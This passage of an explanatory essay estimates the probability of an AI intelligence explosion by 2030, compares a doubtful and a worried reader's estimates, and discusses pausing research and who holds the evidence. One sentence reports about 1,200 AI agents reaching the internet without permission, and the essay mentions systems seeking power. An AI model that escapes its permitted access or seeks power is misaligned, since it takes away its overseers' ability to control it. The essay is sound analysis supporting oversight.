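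If the uncertainty in r is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the three intervals give chances of about 74, 51 and 97 percent that r is above 1. These figures allow for statistical error but not for the possibility that the method counts gains from extra chips as the researchers' work.

Two imagined readers might use this evidence as follows to estimate the probability that an intelligence explosion begins by the end of 2030. Each probability is conditional on the links above it holding.

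| Link | Doubtful reader | Worried reader |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do nearly all AI research | 40% | 80% |
| r is above 1 | 50% | 75% |
| Computing power, data and slow processes still allow a tenfold pace | 20% | 60% |
| Companies and governments don't slow it enough to prevent it | 50% | 70% |
| Intelligence explosion | 2% | 25% |

The readers' totals differ by a factor of about 12. They disagree most, by a factor of three, about computing power and the other physical limits, so better measurements there would narrow the gap most. Further news about how much code AI writes would affect only the first row, where the readers differ by a factor of two.

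The rows also depend on each other. If much of the past progress came from using more chips, then the estimate of r is too high and computing power is a tighter limit than it seems, so one mistake would inflate the estimates in two rows. But a workforce good enough to automate research might find ways to experiment with fewer chips. The table also covers only software progress, and AI could speed up chip production too.

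Getting a probability of catastrophe from either total would require a further estimate for the harm, including the chance that the systems seek power. A general allowance for errors in the argument dominated the collider estimates, but it would change these totals little because both are high.

### A process that people can stop

No one could have removed the soot from the atmosphere after a nuclear war or refrozen a collapsed ice sheet, but the AI loop runs in data centres owned by a few companies, and people have to pay for and permit each round. People have already interrupted the loop for safety. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models some weeks after about 1,200 of its AI agents had reached the internet without permission.

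Companies that pause keep the better algorithms they have found and can resume from the same point, so a pause does not reverse their progress. Each company also has a reason to continue if it believes that its rivals will. The time available for a decision shrinks as the loop speeds up. At ten times the present pace, a law that takes a year to pass would come after ten years' worth of progress at today's rate. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare measures in advance, including limits on how much capabilities may rise in a given period and ways to pause particular research in data centres.

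Human control also makes the claim harder to test. Companies and governments respond to warnings about AI, whereas forecasts about the Atlantic don't affect the ocean. If they slow the research and no explosion follows, the warning might have been wrong or might have prevented one. A fair test therefore requires a prediction of what will happen at a given level of staff, chips and restriction.

### Who holds the evidence

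In the nuclear winter dispute, outsiders could check how the laboratories' affiliations influenced their assumptions, because the fuel loads were in the papers. Most of the corresponding data on AI are inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues found no published figures for the share of R&D spending that goes on running AI researchers, although the strength of the feedback depends on that share.

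The companies have mixed incentives to claim that AI will soon improve itself, because the claim may attract investors but may also invite regulation. Several of their employees signed Chan's paper in a personal capacity, and it calls for more oversight of the companies. That is some evidence of the employees' sincerity. But the figures still aren't independent, and readers can't correct for bias in data that nobody outside the companies has seen.

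Cunningham and colleagues list what the companies could publish without revealing much: how fast their software becomes more efficient, how they divide spending among people, experiments and AI researchers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The most informative test would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Because that would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling only the researchers would barely speed up progress, then computing power does limit it.

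Outside auditors could check the answers and repeat the measurements every few months, while oceanographers studying the Atlantic have to wait much longer. If several software doublings in a row each took less time than the one before, with human staff and chips held constant, a doubtful reader would have to raise their estimates of both r and the computing limit. If AI did nearly all the research and doublings still took as long as before, a worried reader would have to lower theirs.
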